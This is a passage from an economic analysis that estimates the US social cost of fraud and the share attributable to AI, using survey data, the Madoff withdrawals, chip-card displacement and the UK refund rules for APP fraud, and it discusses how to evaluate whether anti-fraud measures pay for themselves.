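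The links were statistically reliable but weak. Perceived risk had a link of 0.17 with avoiding online shopping, 0.09 with avoiding online banking and 0.06 with avoiding posting personal information on social networks, where 1 would be a perfect link. The shopping figure corresponds to about 3% of the variation in who avoids shopping online. The survey took place at a single time, so it can't show whether fear caused avoidance or whether people who dislike online services also worry more about them.

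Confidence made a larger difference. Among people with no confidence in their ability to use the internet safely for transactions, 27% avoided online shopping, compared with 11% of the very confident. For online banking, the figures were 24% and 9%. The unconfident had experienced less cybercrime, so the number of victims is a poor predictor of how many people avoid these services. Riek, Abramova and Böhme (2017), in *Analyzing Persistent Impact of Cybercrime on the Societal Level*, used three such surveys from 2012 to 2014 and again linked experience of cybercrime with avoidance, including avoidance of unfamiliar websites.

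In the six-country survey, fewer than 10% of victims said they had stopped shopping online, but more than 20% tried to avoid it and 65% bought only from familiar or well-known sites. Of the people whose PayPal accounts criminals had misused, 29% closed them. Buying only from familiar shops is a small inconvenience for customers, but it hurts small and new sellers. Part of the sellers' loss is a transfer to larger competitors, and the rest is a loss to society because customers face less choice and weaker competition.

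None of these surveys estimates the dollar value of the losses from avoidance. That would require the number of transactions people gave up and how much each would have benefited them. Until those data are available, the 2010 British figures from Anderson and colleagues, $700m for shoppers alone and $2.3bn with merchants, are a useful starting point. Scaling them by the size of the economy gives roughly $6bn to $19bn a year for the United States. Online shopping has grown enormously since 2010, so each person who avoids it gives up more, but there are probably fewer such people.

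### Savers who left their advisers after Madoff

Bernard Madoff's investment scheme, which collapsed in December 2008, provides the clearest evidence that one fraud can change the behavior of people it didn't defraud. Madoff paid existing clients with money from new ones while reporting invented profits. A court ordered $17bn in restitution.

*Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) uses court records that list the names and addresses of more than 10,000 victims of Bernie Madoff's fraud. It compares investment advisers whose clients lived near many victims with advisers whose clients did not, before and after the fraud collapsed. Savers in the affected areas withdrew money from advisers who had nothing to do with Madoff. Estimated withdrawals across the industry totaled $363bn, and victims' own losses could explain less than 5% of that. Affected advisers were over 40% more likely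 to close. The money had not returned four years later.

Madoff's fraud collapsed in the middle of the financial crisis, which could also explain the withdrawals. He also recruited many clients from among older, wealthy Jewish investors, who may have reacted differently to falling markets. Gurun and colleagues compared areas with similar wealth, age and religious composition, controlled for house prices, and found no similar pattern of withdrawals before the fraud came to light. Withdrawals were concentrated in areas with large Jewish populations, which suggests that news of the fraud spread through social ties. The effect on bank deposits faded within about ten miles. These checks make it likely that the fraud caused the withdrawals, though the $363bn total also depends on extending the estimate to the whole industry.

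Savers still owned the $363bn, so it is not a social cost. At least 27% of it, or $98bn, went into bank deposits. If deposits earned four percentage points less a year than the investments, these savers gave up about $3.9bn a year. The loss to society is smaller, because whoever bought the investments earned those returns instead, and part of the difference was payment for taking risk. That loss comes from poorer matching of risk to savers, less money for risky firms, and the cost of closing sound advisory businesses.

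Some of the caution may also have been wise. An investor who moves from an unaudited fund to a bank after learning how such funds fail is avoiding a real danger. An indirect cost arises only when people avoid something that would have been good for them. The study shows how large these reactions can be, but multiplying annual fraud losses by 20 is not a sound way to estimate lost trust, because most frauds are not national news.

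### Do AI fakes reduce trust?

AI fakes could have a similar effect if people stop believing genuine calls, videos or messages. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 fact checks that the British charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026. They rated 46 of the items checked as having real potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, including scam losses and lower trust in the police and courts.

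The researchers rated the items' potential effects but did not measure anyone's trust before and after seeing them, so this is not direct evidence that AI fakes reduce trust. AI involvement was certain in only 33 of the fact checks, and most of the items concerned politics, not fraud. The researchers cite American work linking the belief that disinformation is widespread to lower satisfaction with democracy. If that is right, alarming warnings about fakes could damage trust even among people who never see a fake.

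Researchers could directly test whether realistic fakes reduce trust by randomly assigning people to see either a fake or a harmless video, then measuring whether each group accepts a genuine call from its bank or makes a legitimate payment. Without such a result, researchers estimating AI's cost should mention lost trust but leave it out of the total.

General worry about fraud is easier to document. In Scotland in 2014–15, 54% of adults worried about someone using their card or bank details for fraud (Levi 2017, *Assessing the trends, scale and nature of economic cybercrimes*). Only 17% expected it to happen to them in the next year, and 5% had experienced card fraud in the previous year. Worry is unpleasant in itself, but this kind of survey doesn't measure how much people would pay to be rid of it.

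### Victims' health and time

A count of direct losses can easily miss distress and ill health, since no money changes hands. Together with lost work and support, they make up £1,248 of the Home Office average, which is more than the money taken.

Gallup's survey implies that scammers took money from about 15.5 million American adults in 2025. Applying the British estimate of harm per victim, about $1,600, gives a total of $25bn. If harm instead rises in proportion to the money lost, the total is $99bn. The lower figure is more plausible, because someone who loses $10,000 is unlikely to suffer ten times as much as someone who loses $1,000. But Gallup's count omits victims of unauthorized fraud, so $25bn may be too low. Using a higher American value for a year in full health would also raise the estimate.

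The money lost is also a poor guide to harm because the same loss can hurt some victims more than others. In the Social Market Foundation's survey, 31% of victims said their latest fraud had a "major" economic impact. That share was higher among people with incomes of £20,000 or less and among those over 65, although the older victims also lost the most on average, at £6,758.

Estimates of the time victims lose vary widely. Victims in the six-country survey spent an average of six to eight hours dealing with their worst incident, and about a fifth of scam victims spent more than 20. Anderson and colleagues cite a survey of 203 clients of an American charity for identity theft victims, who spent an average of 68 hours in 2009. The six-country survey is a better basis for an average because it is larger and representative, while the charity's survey covered only people who had needed its help.

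### Forced labor

Many workers in Southeast Asian scam compounds are victims of trafficking, and their suffering is a cost of fraud that no bank record or victim survey includes. The ransoms that families pay to free them belong with direct losses, because that money is taken from victims. The workers' loss of freedom, injuries and lost years need a separate value.

The United States Institute of Peace's figures of $63.9bn a year and $350 per worker per day imply about 500,000 workers. If half of them are held against their will, and captivity removes half the value of a year in full health, which the UK puts at £70,000, the annual harm is about $45,000 per captive, or $11bn in total.

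Both parts of this calculation are assumptions, and the headcount is uncertain. Even so, the result is large enough that a worldwide estimate should include forced labor. A U.S. estimate should list it separately because most of the people harmed are in other countries, even though some of the money that funds the compounds comes from Americans.

### The American figures and how far to trust them

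The rows below overlap in places and use different prices, so they should not be added as they stand.

| Item | Best US figure or range, per year | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Banks' prevention and case handling | $18bn to $39bn | Weak: scaled from England and Wales |
| Businesses' defense against fraud | $17bn to $39bn | Weak: same source, with two conflicting counts of frauds |
| Police, courts and prisons | $5bn to $11bn | Weak: scaled from England and Wales |
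| Platforms and telephone companies | No figure yet; requires company or regulator data | The British averages for individuals leave them out |
| Households' protection | $13bn to $20bn, for all computer security | Moderate for Europe in 2015, weak for American fraud |
| Extra identity checks due to AI | $3.4bn for each minute a week per adult | Illustration only |
| Blocked payments, delays and training | $4.8bn for each hour of training per worker; the rest needs bank data | Illustration only |
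| Avoided online services | $6bn to $19bn | Weak: scaled from British data for 2010 |
| Savers leaving advisers | Probably below $3.9bn for the money moved to banks after Madoff | Good for the withdrawals, weak for their social cost |
| Trust lost because of AI fakes | Leave out of the total | Ratings of potential harm, not measured effects |
| Victims' distress, lost work and health care (direct loss) | $25bn to $99bn, probably nearer the low end | Moderate for Britain, weak when scaled |
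| Forced labor in scam compounds | About $11bn worldwide | Very weak: depends on assumed shares |

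## Adding the costs up: a worked estimate for the United States

Before adding the U.S. figures, an estimator has to convert them to the same year's prices, remove overlaps, and choose a low, central and high value for each cost. The central value is the midpoint of the range unless the evidence favors one end.

Two lines needed adjusting for inflation. Households' spending on computer security was in 2015 prices, and American prices have risen by about a third since then, so the range becomes $18bn to $27bn. The three cases assume that a quarter, a half and three quarters of this spending protects against fraud rather than viruses. The figures for avoided online services date from 2010, and inflation raises them to between $9bn and $28bn. The central value of $15bn is nearer the low end because some of the sales that merchants lose go to their competitors.

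Applying the average British harm per victim to Gallup's 15.5 million victims gives a starting estimate of $25bn for harm to victims. *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026), a survey of 3,110 adults by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), an international anti-fraud group, found that 9% had lost money or data. That implies about 24 million people and $38bn of harm. Some of them lost only data, so the central value is $30bn.

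| Cost in 2025 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money taken from individuals | $35bn | $80bn | $170bn |
| Money taken from businesses | $3bn | $10bn | $20bn |
| Victims' distress, lost work and health care | $25bn | $30bn | $99bn |
| Banks' prevention and case handling | $18bn | $28bn | $39bn |
| Businesses' defense against fraud | $17bn | $28bn | $39bn |
| Police, courts and prisons | $5bn | $8bn | $11bn |
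| Households' protection against fraud | $4bn | $11bn | $20bn |
| Extra identity checks because of AI | $0 | $1bn | $3bn |
| Avoided online services | $9bn | $15bn | $28bn |
| Total | $116bn | $211bn | $429bn |
| Per adult | $430 | $790 | $1,610 |

The line for identity checks assumes that the average adult spends no time on them in the low case, 15 seconds a week in the central case and a minute a week in the high case.

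Stolen money makes up between 33% and 44% of the total in all three cases, so most of the social cost comes from other sources. Readers who regard stolen money as a transfer can subtract $90bn from the central total, which leaves $121bn.

The totals leave out spending by online platforms and telephone companies, blocked payments, staff training and lost trust, because nobody has good American figures for them. They also exclude credit card fraud, fraud against the government and forced labor in the scam compounds.

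### The part due to AI

The AI shares of 3%, 10% and 30% apply to the money taken, and also to victims' harm and the cost of handling cases afterwards, because more fraud means more distressed victims and more work for banks and police. Going by the British breakdown, case handling makes up about $26bn of the central defense figure.

AI-attributable cost = AI share × (money taken + harm to victims + case handling) + extra identity checks

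| Case | Calculation | Total | Per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% × ($38bn + $25bn + $16bn) + $0 | $2.4bn | $9 |
| Central | 10% × ($90bn + $30bn + $26bn) + $0.8bn | $15bn | $58 |
| High | 30% × ($190bn + $99bn + $36bn) + $3.4bn | $101bn | $380 |

The estimate leaves out other prevention spending because nobody has published how much banks and firms have added in response to AI. The formula also assumes that AI creates more victims. If AI mainly makes the same victims lose more, the harm rises by less than 10%.

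The high case is very unlikely because it combines the highest losses with the highest AI share. With central losses and the 30% share, the cost attributable to AI would be about $45bn.

### Six accounting errors

Each of these errors is easy to make with published figures. The table shows what each would do to the central total of $211bn.

| Error | Change | Wrong total |
|---|---|---|
| Adding refunds to victims' losses | +$44bn | $255bn |
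| Counting cleanup costs twice | +$26bn | $237bn |
| Treating all security spending as caused by fraud | +$26bn | $237bn |
| Adding AI cases to a total that contains them | +$15bn | $226bn |
| Scaling British losses by GDP | −$43bn | $168bn |
| Using 2024 losses for 2025 | −$17bn | $194bn |

An estimator who made all four of the upward errors would reach $322bn, about 50% too much.

The refund error double-counts the $44bn that consumers recovered, according to the Federal Reserve's survey. Money taken back from criminals does lower the total. The FBI reports that its recovery team handled 3,900 cases in 2025 and froze $679m of the $1.16bn that criminals had tried to take. Even if victims got all the frozen money back, the central total would fall by only 0.3%.

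Two of the errors come from figures for security sales. The American share of the $200bn in worldwide sales is about $53bn. If half of that pays for cleanup, as Lukosiute and colleagues assumed, adding all $53bn counts $26bn twice. The other $26bn pays for prevention, but much of that spending would continue without fraud, and the lines for businesses and households already include the rest.

Overlapping definitions can also cause double counting. Lukosiute and colleagues list stolen money and ransoms under both direct costs and response costs. Their total for businesses avoids this problem because it takes both types of cost from a single survey figure, but someone who used their definitions to collect the two types from different sources would count the stolen money twice.

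The AI error in the Consumer Federation of America's press release is small in the central case but would add $101bn in the high case.

Scaling British losses by GDP would understate American ones. The Home Office estimates that British individuals lost about £3.2bn, which scales to $37bn for the United States, less than half of the $80bn that American evidence supports. Criminals don't choose targets by income alone. For example, Lukosiute and colleagues cite data from the security company Kaspersky showing that ransomware is less common in Russia and nearby countries, probably because many of the gangs operate from Russia. The low defense figures still rely on GDP scaling because no American equivalent exists.

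The FBI and the FTC count a loss in the year the victim reports it, while Gallup asked about scams that happened in 2025. If victims wait six months on average to report and reported losses grow by 27% a year, the losses reported in a year understate those that occurred in it by about 11%.

A larger error comes from combining figures for different years. The House Financial Services Committee's *Fighting Back* (2026) starts with the $15.9bn in losses that consumers reported to the FTC for 2025 and adjusts for victims who did not report. The law firm Orrick, in *House Financial Services Committee Republicans' report calls for coordinated approach* (2026), summarizes the result as a true loss closer to $200bn. But the $195.9bn upper estimate that the FTC gave Congress was for 2024, when reported losses were $12.8bn. The same method applied to 2025 would give about $240bn. Combining the two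 years implies a multiplier of about 12.6 instead of 15.3, which understates the FTC's adjustment.

### Which inputs matter most

A sensitivity check changes one input at a time from its low to its high value and keeps the others at their central values. The inputs below are listed in order of their effect on the total for all fraud.

| Input | Low to high | Total for all fraud | AI-attributable part |
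|---|---|---|---|
| Money taken from individuals | $35bn to $170bn | $166bn to $301bn | $11bn to $24bn |
| Harm to victims | $25bn to $99bn | $206bn to $280bn | $15bn to $22bn |
| Scaling of British defense costs | $40bn to $89bn | $187bn to $236bn | $14bn to $16bn |
| Avoided online services | $9bn to $28bn | $205bn to $224bn | No change |
| Money taken from businesses | $3bn to $20bn | $204bn to $221bn | $15bn to $16bn |
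| Households' protection against fraud | $4bn to $20bn | $204bn to $220bn | No change |
| Extra identity checks | $0 to $3bn | $210bn to $213bn | $15bn to $18bn |
| AI share of losses | 3% to 30% | No change | $5bn to $45bn |

Money taken from individuals matters most for the total, and its range depends almost entirely on the unknown share of losses of $10,000 or more that victims report. According to the FTC, only 13% of people who reported a loss in 2024 had lost that much. Better data on this small group would improve the estimate more than better data on everything else combined. The data probably exist, since 79% of victims in a survey by Stop Scams Alliance and Gallup told at least one organization about the scam, most often a bank. If American banks pooled their records of large frauds, as British banks do, researchers could match them to federal complaints and measure the reporting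 rate directly.

Harm to victims comes second because the high value rests on the assumption that distress rises in proportion to the money lost. American evidence shows that distress is common but does not put a dollar value on it. In *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (Stop Scams Alliance and Gallup, 2026), 73% of adults whose household had experienced a scam reported harm to their mental health or wellbeing. A survey that asked how long the harm lasted and how severe it was would make it possible to repeat the Home Office's calculation with American data.

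The AI share affects the estimate of AI-attributable costs about three times as much as the next most important input, so better loss data would hardly improve that estimate.

The low and high totals apply only if every input is wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely. If the errors were independent, the usual way to combine them would be to square each input's distance from its central value, add the squares and take the square root. This gives a range of about $160bn to $330bn for all fraud. The true range is somewhat wider, because more victims would raise both the money taken and the harm.

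### Why published totals differ

| Published total | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, 2025 | $15.9bn | Losses consumers reported |
| FBI, 2025 | $20.9bn | Reported losses from all online crime |
| GASA, 2025 edition | $64bn | Scam losses in a survey |
| Gallup, 2025 | $68bn | One scam per household, without unauthorized fraud |
| Federal Reserve, 2025 | $100bn | Individuals' losses before recoveries, without credit cards |
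| Consumer Federation of America, 2025 | $148.2bn | FBI total multiplied by 7.1 |
| FTC, 2024 | $31.3bn to $195.9bn | Consumers' losses, adjusted for reporting |

These figures all measure losses, so they should be compared with the $90bn in money taken, not the $211bn. The FTC's upper estimate is close to $211bn by coincidence, since it covers only money that consumers lost, which accounts for $80bn of the central total.

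The three surveys agree quite well, allowing for differences in scope. The GASA figure comes from its 2025 survey, reported in Georgia CEO's *Scams Total $64B in Losses and Impact 7 in 10 Americans* (2025). Gallup's figure is similar, and the Federal Reserve's is higher partly because it includes stolen debit card details. This agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, since all three surveys can miss the rare victims who lose millions.

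The Consumer Federation's total is $58bn higher than the money taken, mainly because it scales up reported dollars using the share of victims who report. It also includes losses from hacking and data breaches, and losses from abroad. Almost $1.6bn of the FBI's total comes from complainants outside the United States, and multiplying by 7.1 turns that into about $11bn.

The Consumer Federation of America gives a total of $148.2bn and a figure of $1,009 per household, but the two have different bases. The $1,009 comes from $134bn, the part of the total that the FBI could assign to a state. Dividing the full total by the 132.7 million American households gives $1,116.

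### Uses and limits of the estimate

This rough estimate puts the social cost of fraud in the United States in the low hundreds of billions of dollars, so a total of $20bn or several trillion is either wrong or measures something else. It can also show which types of cost are large enough to matter. In the central case, defense spending is similar in size to the money taken, at $76bn against $90bn. Defense spending is larger than the money taken in the low case and much smaller in the high case, so a claim that Americans spend more on defense than they lose would need better figures for both.

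Some AI policies set dollar thresholds for severe harm. Lukosiute and colleagues note that the AI company xAI and SB 53, a California law on large AI developers, both use $1bn. The AI-attributable part of the estimate is above that even in the low case, at $2.4bn a year. But safety policies mostly concern single events, whereas AI-enabled fraud consists of many small crimes committed with models from several developers. Whether their yearly total should count toward a threshold is a policy question.

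The estimate also can't show how much AI changed fraud from one year to the next. Suppose fraud stays the same next year, but victims report 22% of large losses, up from 20%. An estimator who kept using 20% would wrongly conclude that losses had risen by about $7bn, almost half of the central estimate of AI-attributable cost. The AI share is a judgment, so the estimated AI-attributable cost would rise faster than total fraud only if the estimator raised that share.

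## How to test whether an anti-fraud measure pays for itself

To decide which anti-fraud measures to buy, a bank or government needs to know how much of the social cost of fraud each one removes, compared with what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Even a perfect estimate of the social cost is not enough to make that decision.

net benefit = social cost avoided − cost of the measure

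Suppose a group of banks spends $10m on a new payment check, and its losses fall by $30m over the next year. Losses were already falling, and 20% of the drop, or $6m, would have happened anyway. Criminals took 40% of the remaining $24m, or $9.6m, from other banks' customers instead. This movement of fraud to another channel, target or country is called displacement. The check therefore avoided $14.4m of losses, and its net benefit was $4.4m. Subtracting only the cost from the $30m fall in losses would have given $20m.

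The $4.4m net benefit counts only the money taken. In the central American estimate, each dollar taken also causes about 33 cents of harm to victims and 29 cents of case handling. Including both raises the net benefit to $13.4m. Readers who treat stolen money as a transfer would count only the harm and the handling, about $9m, and find that the check loses $1m. The $10m cost should also include the time of honest customers whose payments the check delays.

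### Why the next dollar matters

The average return is the total cost avoided divided by the total spent, which is $1.44 per dollar here. The marginal return is what the next dollar would avoid. The two can differ a lot, as they would if the banks had introduced the check in three stages:

| Stage | Cost | Losses avoided | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large payments | $4m | $9.0m | $2.25 |
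| Medium payments | $3m | $4.0m | $1.33 |
| Small payments | $3m | $1.4m | $0.47 |
| Whole measure | $10m | $14.4m | $1.44 |

The measure as a whole has a net benefit of $4.4m, but checking small payments loses $1.6m. Without that stage, the net benefit would be $6m.

Someone with a fixed budget should move money to the measure with the highest marginal return. A police unit that avoids only $1.20 of losses per dollar on average should still get the next dollar if that dollar would avoid $1.50 there and less elsewhere. Marginal returns can rise at first. A shared database of suspicious accounts does little until most banks have joined, so the fifth million dollars spent on it may avoid more losses than the first.

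Most evaluations measure a whole program, so they estimate its average return. Estimating the marginal return requires comparing different amounts of the same measure, such as banks that check payments above $500 with similar banks that check only those above $1,000.

### How much a firm should spend

The best-known model of this decision for a single firm comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds with the firm's present security, and *S* the chance after the firm spends a further *z* dollars. *L* is what a successful attack would cost the firm, multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. Then:

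expected net benefit = (*v* − *S*) × *L* − *z*

The firm should keep spending until the next dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar helps less than the one before, and they tried two families of formulas for *S*. In both, the best amount to spend is never more than about 37% (1 ÷ *e*) of the expected loss before any spending, *v* × *L*, and usually much less.

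One of their formulas is *S* = *v* ÷ (*az* + 1), where *a* measures how well the spending works. Suppose a firm is certain to face an attack that would cost it $400,000 and has a 50% chance of succeeding. If spending $100,000 would halve that chance, the best amount to spend is about $41,000, or 21% of the expected loss of $200,000. Spending that much avoids $59,000 of losses, an average return of $1.41 per dollar. Spending another $41,000 would avoid only $32,000 more.

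The 37% limit depends on the formula for *S*. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later summary of the model, credits Lelarge and Baryshnikov with extending the limit to many other formulas. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found exceptions where enough spending removes a threat almost completely. The best amount to spend can then reach 50% of the expected loss under the original assumptions, and nearly 100% if one technical condition is relaxed. For example, if $90,000 would eliminate an expected loss of $100,000, and smaller sums would reduce the loss only in proportion, the firm should spend the $90,000.

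The model also treats the threat as fixed, but criminals respond to defenses. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and gains, and finds that a firm's best choice may be to spend as much as its entire potential loss. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a defender whose purchases of AI give the attacker more reason to buy AI too, because there is more defense to wear down. Attacks can also come in waves. In simulations, *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) found that adjusting spending as attacks arrive works much better than following a fixed plan.

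People still use the limit as a general rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, recommends spending no more than a third of the expected harm on controlling AI agents. The limit is a share of the unknown amount that people would lose without the spending, so the United States is not necessarily overspending on fraud defense, even though the central estimate of that spending is 84% of the money taken.

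#### Firms that don't bear the losses

In the formula, *L* includes only the firm's own loss. If the firm in the example were a bank that refunded half of its customers' losses, *L* would fall to $200,000 and the best amount for the bank to spend would be zero. Spending $41,000 would still reduce the combined losses of the bank and its customers by $59,000. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that firms may rationally spend too little on security for this reason. Full refunds would only partly solve the problem, because *L* would still exclude customers' distress.

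Displacement can have the opposite effect. The banks in the first example saved $24m, but society saved only $14.4m, because some of the fraud moved to other banks' customers. The banks would have gained from the check even if it had cost $20m, which is more than it saved society.

### Study designs, from strongest to weakest

The 20% and 40% in the first example are invented. In practice, such figures have to come from a study that estimates what would have happened without the measure. The designs below are in order of how well they measure the size of an effect.

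| Design | What it compares | What it can establish for fraud | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | People who get the measure by chance and people who don't | The effect on the people in the trial | Rarely possible for laws or police raids |
| Staggered introduction with comparison groups | Banks or regions that start at different times | The effect of a rule or system in real use | Fraud may move to the comparison group |
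| Interrupted time series | Trends before and after a start date | Whether fraud changed suddenly when a national measure began | Other changes at about the same time |
| Before-and-after comparison | One figure before and one after | Whether losses changed | No evidence of the cause |
| Theory-based evaluation | The expected chain of effects and the evidence for each step | Whether and how the measure probably contributed | No dollar figure by itself |

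Randomized trials work well for warnings and payment checks because a bank can use them with some customers and not others. The trials need many participants because fraud is rare. If 0.5% of customers would lose money in a year and a warning cuts that to 0.4%, a trial needs about 70,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Measuring the effect on dollars lost takes a much larger trial because a few victims lose very large amounts. If the standard deviation of victims' losses is five times the average, the trial needs about 1.8 million people in each group.

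Displacement can also make comparisons misleading. Say two banks each lose $50m a year to fraud, and one introduces a check that cuts its losses to $35m. Criminals move $6m of fraud to the other bank, whose losses rise to $56m. Comparing the two banks suggests the check prevented $21m of fraud, but total losses fell by only $9m. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing a comparison group that criminals are unlikely to move to, and by separately measuring fraud in the places they are likely to move to.

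When a rule starts everywhere on the same day, there is no comparison group, so researchers often use an interrupted time series. With many monthly figures, they can project the earlier trend and compare it with what happened, but they can't separate the effects of two measures that start close together. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) had this problem in the UK, where mandatory refunds for victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud began on 7 October 2024 and, on 30 October, a new law gave banks more time to hold suspicious payments.

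A before-and-after comparison is even weaker because it ignores the trend. Losses reported to the FBI were growing by more than 20% a year, so a measure that cut them by 10% would have looked like a failure because they would still have risen.

Frontier Economics used a theory-based evaluation, which sets out how a policy should work and checks each step. For a refund rule, the steps might be that banks face higher costs, so they improve their checks, stop more payments and reduce fraud. If banks improved their checks before anyone proposed the rule, the rule probably didn't cause the improvement. Checking each step can give more convincing evidence of whether a policy worked than a simple before-and-after comparison, but calculating a return still requires an estimate of the losses avoided.

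### Chip cards and the move online

Payment cards are the standard example of displacement. The magnetic stripe on an older card holds the same data for every payment, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes the card much harder to copy, but the chip gives no protection when someone types a stolen card number into a website. Sullivan (2013), in *The U.S. adoption of computer-chip payment cards*, reported that fraud moved to less secure channels in countries that adopted chips.

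The UK introduced chip cards with a PIN in 2004. Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005) reports that fraud in online, phone and mail orders rose from £70.2m in the first half of 2004 to £90.6m in the first half of 2005. Over the same period, total card fraud fell from £252.6m to £219.4m, so other card fraud fell by £53.6m. If the whole £20.4m rise in remote fraud was displaced from other card fraud, it offset 38% of that fall.

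But remote fraud was already growing, and had risen by 24% in 2004, according to The Register's *UK card fraud hits £505m* (2005). If it had grown at the same rate in the next year, displacement would account for only about £3.6m, or 7% of the fall in other card fraud. Over the whole of 2005, remote fraud grew slightly more slowly, by 21%, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud says APACS*. These comparisons may understate displacement, since chip cards were already spreading in 2004 and could have caused some of that year's growth.

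| UK card fraud | Copied cards | Remote purchases | All card fraud | Loss per £100 spent on cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £130m | £151m | £504m | 14p |
| 2008 | £170m | about £329m | £610m | 12p |
| 2016 | £37m | £432m | £618m | 8.4p |
| 2025 | £5m | £424m | £595m | 5.7p |

The 2016 and 2025 figures come from UK Finance. The rates for the earlier years, and the 54% share used to calculate remote fraud in 2008, come from The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact*.

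Electronic Payments International, a trade publication, reported that copied-card fraud rose at first because criminals copied British cards and used them in countries without chips. Losses in British shops fell by 67% between 2004 and 2009, but counting only those losses would miss the fraud that moved abroad. Remote fraud more than doubled between 2004 and 2008, but online shopping was growing too. From 2001 to 2008, remote fraud rose by 243% and online shopping by 524%, so the growth in shopping could explain all of the growth in remote fraud.

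In the United States, chip cards appear to have shifted fraud from in-person to remote payments without reducing the overall rate. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) found that chips' share of in-person card spending rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016. In-person fraud fell from $3.68bn to $2.91bn, while remote fraud rose from $3.40bn to $4.57bn. The overall card fraud rate stayed at about 13.5 cents per $100 spent.

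But the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City (2025) found that the rise in the remote fraud rate just after the switch was not statistically significant. Criminals had less reason to move online because they could still use magnetic stripes and often did not need a PIN to use stolen cards. Both countries' figures show why researchers should compare the growth of fraud in the new channel with the growth that would have happened anyway, instead of counting the whole increase as displacement.

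### Success figures that are not returns

UK banks stopped £1.68bn of attempted unauthorized fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 attempted. This figure measures blocked attempts, and UK Finance does not explain how it values them. If a bank blocks four attempts to spend the £500 of credit left on a stolen card and the fifth succeeds, the bank could report that it prevented £2,000 of fraud, or 80p of every £1 attempted, even though the thief took all £500.

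The amount prevented also rises when criminals attack more often. Prevented cheque fraud fell from £550.8m in 2019 to £12.3m in 2023, but actual cheque fraud losses also fell, from £53.6m to £5.6m, so banks had not become that much worse at stopping it. In 2025, prevented unauthorized fraud rose by 11%, but total fraud losses rose by 4% because APP fraud, which the £1.68bn excludes, grew by 19%.

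Savings reported by police units need the same caution. A police unit funded by British banks reported savings of £273m in 2025, up from £64.9m in 2024, but UK Finance does not explain how they were calculated. Calculating the return would require estimating how much the criminals would have taken if the police had not acted, and how much other gangs took in their place.

Counts of removed accounts and websites don't measure the losses prevented, because criminals can replace them cheaply. The savings also depend on how quickly they are removed. If 1,000 fake shops each take $200 a day and would close by themselves after five days, removing them after four days saves at most $200,000, while removing them after one day saves up to $800,000. Both count as 1,000 websites taken down. Platforms should report how long fake shops and accounts stayed up, how many people they reached and how quickly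 criminals replaced them.

Complaint totals are also a poor test, because a campaign that teaches people to recognize and report scams could reduce losses while increasing complaints. A victimization survey that compares losses among people who did and did not see the campaign would be a better test.

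## Returns to payment rules: reimbursement, name checks and recovery of funds

On 7 October 2024 the UK began requiring banks and other payment firms to refund most victims of APP fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank normally has five business days to pay, and it recovers half the cost from the bank that received the money. It may hold back up to £100 per claim, and it can refuse customers who did not take enough care. Neither exception applies to customers whose vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves.

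The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities. It applies to transfers between UK accounts over Faster Payments, the country's instant payment system, and over CHAPS, which handles large same-day payments. It leaves out payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

Many large banks already refunded victims under a voluntary code that began in 2019. In 2023 the code's members refunded 68% of their customers' APP losses, while other firms refunded 17%.

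### Why the receiving bank pays half

Under the old code, a bank whose customers included money mules generally paid nothing when scam money arrived in their accounts. Yet that bank decides who can open an account, and only it can see the money arrive and leave. Suppose criminals send £2m a year to mule accounts at one small payment firm. If all the victims qualify for refunds, the firm now owes half of that, £1m. Spending £300,000 a year on better checks would be worthwhile if it halved the amount arriving, because the firm would save £500,000 in refunds.

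The firms that received the most scam money relative to their total incoming payments improved most under the rule, according to a July 2026 evaluation by the consultancy Frontier Economics for the UK's payments regulator. Before the rule, their rates were 25 to 40 times those of the best performers. The five worst firms then cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five best cut theirs by 23% at most, and some made no improvement. One member of the old code told the evaluators that it would not have made major changes to its mule controls at that time without the rule.

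This pattern is the best evidence that the rule itself reduced fraud, but it has other possible explanations. Firms with unusually high fraud in one period tend to have less in the next, even if nothing changes. Some of the worst firms also had weak controls and might have caught up with other firms without the rule.

### How the evaluation reached £73m

The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group, and Frontier Economics used a theory-based method. Frontier collected data from 23 firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments, interviewed 25 organizations and surveyed 15.

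To measure the fall in losses, Frontier Economics compared April to December 2023 with October 2024 to September 2025. It left out the months between because firms were already preparing for the rule. It counted each scam on the date of the payment and included only scams reported within six months, so that recent months would not look better because some victims had not yet reported. Scam losses peak in summer, and June to September made up a larger share of the first period (four months of nine) than of the second (four of twelve), so the statistical model adjusted for those months.

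Losses were £6.1m a month (21%) lower after the rule began, equivalent to £73m a year. Changing the length of the preparation period gave reductions of £5.5m to £7.0m a month, and omitting the summer adjustment gave about £7.7m. The fall therefore doesn't depend on one modeling choice, but the model can't show what caused it.

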